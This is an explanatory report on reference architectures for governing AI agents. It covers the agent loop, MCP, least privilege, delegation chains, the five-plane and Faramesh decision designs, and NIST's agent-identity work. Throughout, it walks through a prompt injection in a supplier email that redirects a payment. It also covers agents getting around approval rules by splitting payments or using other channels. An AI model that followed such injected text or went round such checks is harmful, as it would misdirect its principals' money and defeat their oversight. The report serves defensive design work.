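# Reference architectures for governing AI agents and limiting their permissions

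## What a governance architecture for AI agents has to do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out a series of actions with limited supervision. People already use agents to write code, manage files and submit expenses. Because an agent acts inside real systems, someone has to decide beforehand where its authority comes from, who or what checks its actions, when a person must approve them and what is recorded. A reference architecture for agent governance is a reusable design for settling these questions. It specifies the parts of a system, what each does and how they connect, but leaves the choice of products to the builders.

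A hypothetical purchasing agent works for Dana, who orders supplies for a company. The agent can read supplier email, look up orders, send email and pay invoices of up to 500 euros. One supplier email contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank account. Dana has not seen the email, and nobody at the company has confirmed the change. Whether the next payment reaches the right account depends partly on how the model reads the email and partly on the software and rules around the model.

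### The agent loop and the software around it

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as to read a file or make a payment. If it returns a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a compressed version.

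If Dana asks for the open invoices to be paid, the model might request the inbox, then an order, then a payment. For each request, the model produces text that names a tool and fills in the details. Other software, not the model, turns the payment request into a transfer, so a check can stop the payment before the transfer happens.

The loop also has a weakness because Dana's request and the supplier's email reach the model in the same stream of text. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label only influences the model and doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The line about the bank account becomes a successful injection if the agent acts on it.

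According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company trains its models to recognise prompt injections, monitors traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems, but even together these safeguards don't guarantee that every attack will be stopped. An architecture therefore has to limit the damage from injections that get through.

Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes it from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent). Liu divides the harness into eight layers, from the choice of model at the bottom to the user's interface at the top, and defines the fifth by the question "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?"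 This layer contains most of what governance needs, including permission rules and approval gates, where an action waits for a person or an automatic reviewer to allow it.

Anthropic uses the word harness more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. That definition covers two very different kinds of safeguard. The model will usually follow a prompt that says "Never pay more than 500 euros", but a limit in the payment software holds whatever the model does. Codex has both kinds. A message in the prompt describes which files and network connections are open to the agent, and a sandbox, a closed-off area in which commands run, enforces those limits. However, the sandbox covers only the tool that runs commands on the user's machine. Bolin writes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

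Agents connect to many of those other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and software. Anthropic created it and later donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The application that contains the model, called the host, runs a separate connector, called a client, for each outside service. Each client connects to exactly one server, which offers data, prompt templates or tools. Dana's agent might use one server for the mailbox, another for orders and a third for payments. According to the protocol's July 2026 release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, so a safeguard that works with MCP can be applied to a large share of the agents now in use.

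The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between hosts and servers but leaves most governance to others. Its specification requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so a host that never asks the user can still exchange messages with every server.

Two changes in the July 2026 version of the protocol affect where checks can go. The header of each web request now includes the requested tool's name, so a gateway between the agent and the server can permit or refuse the tool without reading the message body. The amount and the bank account are still in the body, so enforcing a rule about 500 euros requires reading it. The new version also drops the protocol's own sessions, which makes each request independent. Any check that depends on the agent's earlier steps must therefore keep its own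 record of them.

### Principals, permissions and the confused deputy

The vocabulary for such checks draws heavily on *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on controlling who may use what on a shared machine. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as "the unit of accountability". For agents, a principal is the person, program or agent in whose name a request arrives. Dana is a principal. The purchasing agent may be another, or it may log in as Dana, in which case the bank cannot tell the two apart. A permission scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that a grant of authority covers. The limit of 500 euros per invoice is part of the agent's scope.

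The tutorial's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles, several of which agent designers now use. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine after a misuse. Under this rule, Dana's agent should be able to email suppliers with open orders and nobody else.

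The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a program whose steps the programmer wrote. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how to establish least privilege when an agent's necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but leaves the question open. For example, the agent may have good reason to write to a courier tomorrow. Narrow permissions would block that message, while broad ones would let an attacker do more through the next prompt injection.

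Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Agents make both harder to follow. An agent's payment request comes from its own login, even when the idea of paying a new account came from a supplier's email. The "always allow" setting that Anthropic offers for individual actions reuses an earlier approval, and users welcome it because repeated prompts tire them until they stop reading.

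Two more of the eight principles are fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege. Under fail-safe defaults, an action is forbidden unless someone has allowed it, so an action nobody considered stays forbidden. Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. An approval gate applies this principle by requiring both the agent's request and Dana's approval.

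Later practice split the checking into two jobs. In NIST's *Glossary*, a policy decision point decides whether the rules allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. In the example, a gateway in front of the payment server could be the enforcement point. It would hold each payment while a separate decision point checked the amount, the supplier and the account. The split lets a company keep one set of rules for many gateways. It also provides a simple test for any agent design, which is whether both jobs are done outside the model whose actions are under review.

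A program can misuse its authority even when every component works as its programmer intended. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had a licence to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

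Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have needed to supply a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

Dana's agent is in the compiler's position because the supplier's email names the account and Dana's grant supplies the right to pay. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. The 1988 remedy partly carries over. If the payment tool accepts only an order number and looks up the account itself, no email can supply the destination account. Sending email is harder to restrict this way because the agent has to write the message, and often pick the recipient, from what it has read.

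### Why checking one request at a time falls short

An ordinary access-control system decides whether one principal may perform one action on one resource. Suppose the supplier in the example has an open invoice for 480 euros, and the payment tool accepts any account number. The agent reads the email, looks up the order and pays 480 euros to the new account, which belongs to a stranger. The system allows this because each step is within the agent's permissions.

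Other combinations pass in the same way. The agent can settle a 2,000-euro invoice with four payments of 500 euros, although Dana never authorized it to pay invoices that large. An agent allowed to look up orders and send email can reveal one supplier's prices to a competitor.

Each of these needs a different check, and ordinary access control can't provide them all. A rule that compares the account with the one on file catches the diverted payment, and an existing system can apply that rule to a single request if someone thought to write it. Catching the split invoice requires a running total across requests, and catching the leaked prices requires a record of what the agent read before it wrote.

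Tallam argues that existing policy engines do not extend to agents, for five reasons. They evaluate each request on its own, without representing the plan it belongs to. They identify only one subject, usually the latest caller, even though authority may have passed from a person through several agents. They cannot natively express that a delegate holds only some of its delegator's powers. They store no state between requests. They return only yes or no, when a more useful response might be to allow a smaller payment or to pause until a person has reviewed the request.

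The points about memory and delegation are the strongest, since better-written rules alone will not supply either. The need to keep track of what data has been used is older than agents. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes a system called ADEPT that tracked the secrecy levels of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those levels. Saltzer and Schroeder called such mechanisms rare and incomplete. Agents make the need common because they routinely mix material from several sources and then act on it.

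*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes the shift as one from access control to action control. It divides an agent's authority into the data it may reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Access control, in the paper's terms, covers only the data. Tallam's five-plane design decides on an action once and enforces the decision in several places. It governs delegated actions, not the model's behaviour, so it would not block a rude email to a permitted supplier.

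### Reference architectures and the five functions

The term reference architecture comes from systems engineering. The US Department of Defense (DoD) defines it as an authoritative source on a subject that "guides and constrains the instantiations of multiple architectures and solutions", as quoted in MITRE's *Role of Reference Architectures* (2015), a set of slides for the department. DoD (2010) acknowledged that the term has multiple definitions. NIST (2013) described its own reference architecture for cloud computing as a generic, high-level model not tied to any vendor's products.

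A reference architecture shows which component applies each control, meaning a safeguard that an organisation can put in place and check. For an agent that makes payments, it puts a decision point between the agent and the payment server, specifies what information the decision needs and shows where the record of the decision goes. It is easy to confuse with a policy document, a product or a control catalogue. A policy document states what ought to happen, for instance that the company pays no account it has not confirmed. A product is working software, such as the payment gateway the company buys. A control catalogue is an organised list of controls, which may include least privilege without specifying which component applies it to a tool call.

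Designs, laws and catalogues differ too much in form for a direct comparison, but each can be examined for how it handles five functions.

| Function | What has to be settled | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation | Which principal is acting, and who gave it authority | Whether the bank sees Dana, the agent, or the agent acting for Dana |
| Permission scoping | Which actions, resources, amounts and times a grant covers | A limit per invoice exists; a daily total and a list of approved accounts do not |
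| Oversight | Which actions wait at an approval gate, and who decides there | Whether a changed bank account holds the payment until Dana confirms it |
| Logging | What an audit record states about the action, the authority behind it, the rule that allowed it and the result | Whether the record links the payment to the email that prompted it |
| Responsibility through controls | Who must put each safeguard in place and show that it works | Who keeps the list of supplier accounts correct |

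Other authors divide these functions differently. Booth and colleagues name identification, authorisation, access delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows. They list data flows separately, as information for deciding what an agent may do next, and treat human approval only as part of identification. Darapaneni and colleagues list seven functions, including evaluation and adaptation, which have no direct counterpart in the table.

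Responsibility is the easiest of the five to leave out, because no component implements it. An audit record can show that the agent paid the wrong account under a rule that allowed the payment, and the company may still not know whose job it was to write a better rule. This can happen with MCP tools, because Bolin makes the tools responsible for their own guardrails, while the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy. A company that connects Dana's agent to a payment server has to find out which side, if either, checks the account number.

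## The five-plane architecture, a complete design for checking agents' actions

Tallam's five-plane architecture, from June 2026, is one of the fullest published designs for checking what agents do. It addresses each of the five objections to existing policy engines. The design checks plans as well as requests and includes the whole delegation chain in each decision. Every grant must satisfy attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may never grow. The design also keeps a record of the session and adds six outcomes to the usual yes and no.

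The paper lists seven threats. An agent may follow an injected instruction, combine permitted tool calls into a forbidden result, or read a whole mailbox when the task concerns one thread. It may get around an approval rule by producing the same effect in a way the rule doesn't name, or use authority that should have been narrowed when it was delegated. People may later be unable to reconstruct what it did. Finally, an agent may change a business process through steps that are each within its authority. In Tallam's example, a user asks an agent to clean up next week's calendar, and it cancels meetings the user meant to keep.

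### One decision, enforced in four places

Companies already check actions in several places. A firewall controls which machines may connect, an identity provider issues logins, device software inspects the machine, and a data-protection tool limits what data leaves the company. Each applies its own rules to one part of the action. All four could let Dana's agent send 480 euros to a stranger's account, because the connection is permitted, the login is valid, the machine passes inspection and the account number isn't secret.

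The five-plane design moves the decision to a new component, the reasoning plane. Despite its name, it is separate from the model and applies written rules to whatever the model proposes. Its four inputs are the principal with its full delegation chain, the agent's current plan, the state of the session and the history of earlier decisions. It produces an outcome, one instruction for each of the four existing systems, and an audit record, which Tallam calls an evidence record.

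The four existing systems become enforcement points:

- The network plane opens or blocks connections and limits their rate.
- The identity plane issues short-lived credentials that carry only the permissions the decision allows.
- The endpoint plane refuses to run the action on a machine or in a container that lacks the required configuration.
- The data plane restricts which records the agent can retrieve, and does so before retrieval. A filter on the agent's output would come too late if the agent had already read prices it had no reason to see.

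Tallam presents the five-plane design as the next step in a shift in corporate security. Google's BeyondCorp stopped trusting people just for being inside the company network and instead checked the user and the device at every request. The five-plane design applies the same idea to every step an agent takes.

The reasoning plane sends its four instructions in parallel. The company's rules determine which planes must confirm before the action goes ahead and which may report later, with a rollback if one of them fails. If a required confirmation doesn't arrive, the action stops. Late reporting saves time, since an identity system needs tens of milliseconds and a detailed data check can take seconds. However, it seems to conflict with Tallam's claim that no action proceeds when only some of the planes have enforced the decision. For payments, which are hard to reverse, a company would need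 to wait for all the planes involved.

Tallam argues that five planes are both necessary and sufficient. Without the identity plane, for example, the agent would keep its full login even if the decision had narrowed its authority. Tallam rejected separate planes for monitoring, compliance and model behaviour because monitoring enforces nothing, compliance requirements are rules for the reasoning plane to apply, and model behaviour occurs before the design acts. The argument that the five planes are sufficient covers only the seven threats on Tallam's own list.

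### Six outcomes besides yes and no

| Outcome | What happens | Example with Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition holds or a time limit passes | The payment waits while the software reloads Dana's current permissions |
| Escalate | A person or a more authorised agent decides | Dana accepts or rejects a new bank account |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | After reading one supplier's prices, the agent can't email other suppliers |
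| Modify | The software rewrites the request | The account on file replaces the one in the request |
| Defer | The action waits for an event, with a deadline | The payment waits until the order system shows a delivery |
| Roll back | The software returns the agent to an earlier state and reverses its actions where possible | The software cancels a payment scheduled for tomorrow |

Ordinary permission means that the reasoning plane doesn't intervene, and refusal is a pause that never ends. Pausing and deferring look alike, but when time runs out, a paused agent resumes, whereas a deferred action goes back to the reasoning plane for another decision. A payment that depends on a missing check should therefore be deferred.

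Whether an action goes to a person for approval depends on the permission it needs, whichever tool the agent uses. If a rule required approval only for emails to outsiders, an agent could still send them information in a calendar invitation. Under Tallam's scheme, both actions need the same permission to transmit information outside the company, so both go to a person.

Tallam similarly claims that an agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large refund into small ones, because every piece needs the permission to pay out money. That works if a person must approve every payout. For Dana's agent, this rule would catch four payments of 500 euros for one invoice, but Dana would also have to approve every routine bill. A running total in the session state would catch the split without those extra approvals.

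Rolling back is the hardest outcome to provide because each action needs a matching action that reverses it, and some actions, such as sending an email, have none. The design sorts actions into reversible, partly reversible and irreversible, and the rules must explicitly authorise irreversible ones. In Tallam's banking example, an executed transfer counts as irreversible, so a person has to approve the transfer before it goes through.

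### How authority shrinks along a chain

Suppose Dana may pay up to 2,000 euros and lets the purchasing agent pay up to 500. The purchasing agent hands payments to a sub-agent, whose limit somebody has mistakenly set to 5,000 euros. A system that checks only the latest caller's limit would let the sub-agent pay 3,000 euros, which is more than Dana may pay.

Tallam's rule is that effective authority is the intersection of the permission sets in the chain, after the software has removed expired permissions from each set:

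K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

K₀ contains what Dana may do, K₁ what the purchasing agent may do and K₂ what the sub-agent may do. An action is in K* only if it is in all three. The payment limit in K* is therefore the lowest of the three limits, min(2,000, 500, 5,000) = 500 euros. The sub-agent can pay an invoice for 480 euros but not one for 1,200, although Dana could pay that one personally.

The software should catch the mistake even earlier, because the attenuation rule requires each delegated set to be a subset of the delegator's set. It would reject a grant of 5,000 euros from an agent that holds only 500. If the wrong configuration gets in some other way, the intersection still limits the damage.

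Every permission must have an end time, and a delegate's permission can't outlast its delegator's. If the purchasing agent's permission to pay expires at 17:00, its set contains no payments after that. The intersection then contains none either, so the sub-agent can't pay anything. A program that skipped the purchasing agent after expiry would wrongly raise the limit to 2,000 euros, because it would compare only 2,000 and 5,000.

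Implementers also have to interpret the formula. Tallam defines a permission as a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and an expiry time. Two payment permissions with different limits are therefore different items, and a literal intersection would contain neither. The software has to treat each permission as the range of payments it covers.

Each delegator signs its grant, so an attacker can't add a link to the chain or change a limit without stealing a signing key.

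Tallam writes that attenuation rules out the confused deputy problem, which is true when the party causing the misuse is in the chain. In Hardy's story, the user had no right to write to the billing file, so the intersection of the user's rights and the compiler's would have excluded that write. (It would also have stopped the compiler from writing its usage statistics, unless it did so under a separate chain.) The supplier who emails Dana's agent isn't in the chain, so the intersection is limited only by what Dana and the agents may do, and it includes paying 480 euros to an account named in the email.

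### The bank-change email, step by step

The design can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves material, selects a tool, fills in the request, sends it, and receives the result, and when the software seals the record. Suppose a company rule requires Dana's approval for any payment to an account other than the one on file.

Dana asks the agent to pay the open invoices. The agent plans to read supplier email, look up the orders and pay. The reasoning plane allows the plan because Dana's permissions and the agent's cover all three steps. The plan doesn't mention a new account, because the agent hasn't read the email yet.

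The agent then searches the mailbox. The data plane limits the search to suppliers with open orders, but the search still returns the email because its sender has an open invoice for 480 euros. When the text comes back, the software can note that it came from outside the company. The design aims to block the effect the injection would have, rather than to recognise the injection itself.

After reading the email, the agent forms a new plan to pay 480 euros to the new account. If the agent's software makes this plan available, the reasoning plane can apply the account rule and escalate to Dana immediately. Otherwise, the agent selects the payment tool. At that point, the reasoning plane can narrow the agent's authority so that the identity plane issues a credential for this invoice only.

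Next, the agent fills in the amount and an account number that doesn't match the one on file. The reasoning plane could modify the request to use the old account number, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the money would go to the wrong place. Escalation is safer, since Dana can call the supplier on a phone number the company already has.

The payment is still on hold when the agent tries to send it. This is the last point at which the software can stop the payment rather than reverse it. Dana learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks and rejects the payment. The payment server never receives the request, and the agent gets a refusal instead of a result. The software then seals a record of the attempted payment, the rule that stopped it and Dana's answer.

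Without the account rule, the payment could still pass every check. Tallam's own email example also depends on the permissions and rules in place. In it, an injected instruction tells an agent to forward the finance team's messages to an outside address. The design stops this if the user lacks permission to forward the messages or if a rule forbids sending anything outside after reading internal material. The architecture provides places to apply such rules, but the company has to write them.

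### Evidence records and linked hashes

Each evidence record contains the full delegation chain, the decision and the rules behind it, a report from each enforcement plane, a cryptographic seal, and identifiers that link it to related records. In the example, these identifiers can connect the rejected payment to the retrieval of the supplier's email. An auditor could then see that the agent read the email before it proposed the payment, although the order of events alone doesn't prove that the email led the agent to propose it.

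The records form a chain in which each record contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and practically any change to the data produces a different hash. If someone alters record 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3. If someone deletes record 2, record 3 contains the hash of a missing record. The records are also signed, so an intruder without the key can't hide the change by rebuilding the later part of the chain.

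The chain alone can't reveal the deletion of its last record, because no later record refers to that one. In 2,000 trials by Tallam, each deleting one record at a random position, the chain alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions and missed those that removed the last record. That percentage depends on the length of the test logs and on deleting at random, whereas an intruder who wanted to hide the most recent payment could delete its record undetected every time.

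The remedy is to periodically attest the hash of the latest record, so that an auditor can compare that hash with the log. With this addition, the program detected all 2,000 deletions. In a running system, records newer than the last attestation could still be deleted without detection. The method also can't show whether a record was accurate when the software wrote it.

### What the reference implementation tested

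Tallam's program implements the decision rules and evidence records, and simulates the agent and the four enforcement planes. Its results matched the intersection formula in all 5,000 tests on random delegation chains of up to six steps. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate more authority than the delegator held. These results show that the program correctly applies the delegation rule, a fairly simple calculation.

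Speed was measured over 20,000 decisions with 32 rules. <br>

The mean time per decision was between about 5 and 15 microseconds for chains of 1 to 16 principals, and 99 per cent of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. An agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, so this part of the check adds almost no delay. The timings exclude the real enforcement planes, where most of the delay would arise. A chain of one principal took 11.0 microseconds on average and a chain of four took 4.9, so the timings are weak evidence of how decision time grows with chain length.

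Another test concerned auditors who have only some of the records. They should still be able to set an outer limit on what the agent did, and that limit should tighten as more records turn up. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, the reconstruction never left out an action that had taken place. Tallam also reports that it never shrank as records were added, but the paper's definition requires that it never grow. The test therefore doesn't establish that the limit tightens in the way Tallam defines.

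Tallam also replayed two of the threats, with no language model choosing the actions. In one, an agent read a confidential document and then tried to send a message outside the company, and the program narrowed the agent's permissions. In the other, a sub-agent tried to write where it had no authority, and the program refused.

The wider claims rest on four invariants, which are properties that should hold for every action:

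- Every action has a decision from the reasoning plane and a matching confirmation from each plane involved.
- The reasoning plane is present at every observable point of the agent's work.
- No action exceeds the intersection of permissions in its chain.
- Every decision leaves enough evidence to show who acted, under what authority and with what result.

Tallam argues for these from the structure of the design but doesn't formally prove them. Tallam also doesn't test the design with a live agent, so the paper doesn't show how many attacks the full design would stop or how much legitimate work it would block. Tallam proposes such a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases.

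Tallam may have a commercial interest. The paper lists an email address at Kamiwaza, a company whose AI orchestration software includes access control and ready-made agents, according to Intel. Tallam also discloses being a member of a Cloud Security Alliance working group on managing autonomous actions, and the paper calls for standards in that field.

### Faramesh and the single boundary

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), from January, puts one mandatory boundary between the agent and anything it can affect. Software first converts each request into a standard form, so that differently worded requests to deploy the same service become identical. It then checks that form and the current state of the system against the rules, and permits, defers or denies the request. The tool acts only if it receives a signed permit for that exact action.

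If Faramesh defers a payment and Dana approves it, the software adds the approval to the system's state and evaluates the payment again. If the company has lowered the agent's limit in the meantime, the payment fails despite the approval.

Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, tested a prototype on one Apple M1 workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. These times include standardising the request and recording the decision, so they aren't comparable with Tallam's microsecond figures. All 200 simulated timeouts and shutdowns ended in a denial or a deferral. When 64 concurrent workers submitted the same action a million times, the prototype never carried it out twice. That would protect Dana from a repeated payment, but the standard form would need to include the invoice number, or a second genuine bill for 480 euros would look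 like a duplicate.

The evidence that agents can't get around the boundary is less clear. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. Yet the prototype's coverage in normal operation was 0.9993, which by the paper's definition means about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but that doesn't explain how those attempts ran without a valid permit.

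Fatmi argues against authorising plans, saying it would mean deciding on actions that don't exist yet, coordinating the order of events across agents and sometimes rolling back an agent's reasoning. Faramesh can still take the past into account, because the system's state can include spending to date. Even without a plan, a rule could catch the 2,000-euro invoice that the agent splits into four payments, and a list of approved accounts would catch the diverted 480 euros.

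### Is one decision point a good idea?

The best argument for a single decision point is that some violations can be detected only by combining information from several places. If an agent is about to email one supplier's prices to another, the mail server has the recipient's address and the order system records which prices the agent looked up. Neither system has both facts, but a reasoning plane with a record of the session does.

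The same concentration makes the reasoning plane a valuable target. Tallam calls its compromise catastrophic, because an attacker who controls it controls every decision. An auditor could rerun the recorded decisions and find those that don't follow from the rules, but only if the attacker hasn't also corrupted the records, and the money may already be gone by then. Independent limits would reduce the damage, and the design allows them, since an action stops when an instruction conflicts with an enforcement plane's own constraints. A company that adopts the design would do well to also keep the 500-euro limit in its payment software.

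Even without an attacker, an outage stops the agents' work, because both designs refuse or hold actions when no decision is available. Tallam places the reasoning plane beside each agent to keep it fast, which could confine an outage to one agent. But if Dana has two purchasing agents with separate session records, each could stay below a daily limit while together they exceed it. Fatmi allows for several copies of the decision service and requires them to use the same rules. If too few copies can agree, the service denies or defers the action.

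The weakest part of Tallam's proposal is its reliance on inspecting plans. An agent like Codex requests tool calls as it goes, and its software may never hold a complete plan that a reasoning plane could inspect. Even an explicit plan can change when the agent reads another email. Tallam acknowledges that few agent systems expose plans and considers a standard way to intercept them the most valuable missing piece.

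Judging a plan is also harder than checking a payment. A rule can count how many meetings a plan would cancel, but it can't easily determine whether the user wanted them cancelled. No existing policy language meets all of Tallam's requirements, and the paper doesn't supply one. A company might use a language model to interpret plans, but the same plan could then get different decisions. That would undermine the audit method, which depends on rerunning a decision and getting the same result.

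For companies that already have agents, Tallam recommends first checking requests as they leave the agent, because every agent system exposes that point. At that stage the design resembles Faramesh, and its main addition is the delegation chain. Checks on retrieval, tool selection and request details come next, and checks on plans come last. Dana's company could have the payment limit, the approved accounts and the running total in place at the first stage, without waiting for software that can judge a plan.

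## Agent identity and delegated permission in NIST's project

Tallam's delegation chain works only if each system can tell the purchasing agent, any sub-agent and Dana apart. Systems often can't, because the agent logs in as its user. NIST took up this problem in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

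### From concept paper to design tenets

The NCCoE's concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They suggested three uses for the agents: helping office staff with everyday tasks, analysing security data and acting on it, and writing and deploying software. Dana's agent belongs to the first group. The initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, because a company has more control over its own agents and the systems they use. A supplier's agent that contacts Dana's company might therefore fall outside the project.

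Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should include, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey the intent behind that action. They also asked how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its work.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In one response, SpruceID (2026) proposed that an agent's identity data cover its owner, the hardware and software it runs on, its permitted actions and its delegation chain "back to a responsible legal person". A legal person can be a company, so the chain for the purchasing agent might end with Dana's employer rather than Dana.

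NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future*, from 27 August, draws on the public comments and argues that many of the identity problems with agents are decades old. In it, NIST promised a second post on the "identity and authorization principles necessary for durable agentic design". That post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues, followed on 27 October.

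The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". SI stands for super intelligence, which the page uses where the concept paper uses AI. The NCCoE now takes comments on a rolling basis.

| Output | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept paper | Published in February |
| Summary of the public comments | Released on an online resource hub |
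| Posts on identity foundations and design tenets | Published in August and October |
| Project description | Planned |
| Demonstration with commercial products | Planned |
| Practice guide with details of the example system | Planned |

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting tokens, the pieces of data that a program presents to a service to show its identity or permissions. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. Booth and colleagues plan to apply the guidelines in the agent project. For now, a company can follow NIST's advice on which standards to use, but it can't copy a working agent system that NIST has built and tested.

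### Why shared passwords and long-lived keys fail

The quickest way to let an agent into a company's systems is to give it a person's password. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, calls this the most pressing threat to agent systems today in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which answers a separate NIST inquiry into agent security. Its members report that AI assistants at private equity firms log in as partners to examine merger documents, and that agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These cases show that the practice has reached sensitive work, but the response doesn't measure how common it is there.

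In each case, the logs attribute the agent's actions to the person. If the purchasing agent uses Dana's password and sends 480 euros to a stranger, the bank's log will show that Dana made the payment. An investigator can't tell from that log whether the agent acted on an injected instruction or Dana typed in the wrong account. Dana could also blame the agent for a payment that Dana made. Shared credentials weaken security monitoring too, since software that looks for unusual behaviour relies on each login belonging to one person with fairly steady habits.

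The password also gives the agent too much authority. Dana may pay up to 2,000 euros and the agent only 500, but the payment server can't apply the lower limit if the agent's requests appear to come from Dana. An agent that runs on Dana's own computer can cause the same problem without a shared password, because it may inherit access to Dana's files, browser sessions and logins. NIST recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox for such agents.

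Many companies use an API key instead, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. The agent can at least have its own key. But NIST objects that API keys give broad access to a service without a way to set finer limits, and that they don't prove identity. Anyone who obtains the key can use it. Companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent that can read its own key may reveal it after a prompt injection.

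Access tokens are better than permanent keys only if they expire soon. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store tokens for agents that last four months, which makes the tokens permanent keys in practice. The group recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes.

Companies can't always make the change alone. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation noted that most language model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access. A company could keep the key in a gateway so that the agent never holds it, but it would then have to run another piece of software. Identity teams also told the foundation that they get days, not months, to connect an agent.

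Consumer agents are harder still, because an online shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials and bind them to their users' identities, but NIST describes the work as early. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

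### What each standard does

NIST would instead give every agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. No single standard covers all of this, so a company would have to combine several.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each workload, or running program, a cryptographic identity that other programs can verify. Software called SPIRE issues the identity after checking facts about the program, such as where it is running. With SPIFFE, the payment server can confirm that a request comes from the purchasing agent's program and not from a script using its name. The identity doesn't show whether Dana asked for the payment. It may also stay the same when someone rewrites the agent's instructions. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently in different contexts,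 and that current systems have no standard way to represent the difference.

OAuth handles delegated access. Dana logs in to the company's authorisation server and agrees to let the agent make payments. The server then issues the agent an access token, so the agent never sees Dana's password. The Model Context Protocol already uses OAuth as its main method for authorising agents. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, provides proof that Dana logged in.

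An ordinary OAuth token describes permission with short labels called scopes. A scope such as "payments" can't express a limit of 480 euros for one invoice. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, replaces the label with structured details such as an amount, an invoice number and a destination account.

Proof of possession protects against token theft. In DPoP, the version NIST mentions, the agent holds a private key and signs a proof for each request. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce the proof, so the payment server rejects the request. The method doesn't help against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a supplier's injected instruction signs the request with its own valid key.

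A transaction token records the original user and the details of a transaction, and it travels with the request through a chain of services. For example, a payment request may pass from a gateway to an accounting service and then to the software that contacts the bank. Without a shared record, that software might receive only the identity of the accounting service. NIST expects transaction tokens to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents delegate it. The tokens are designed for services within one trust domain, typically one company.

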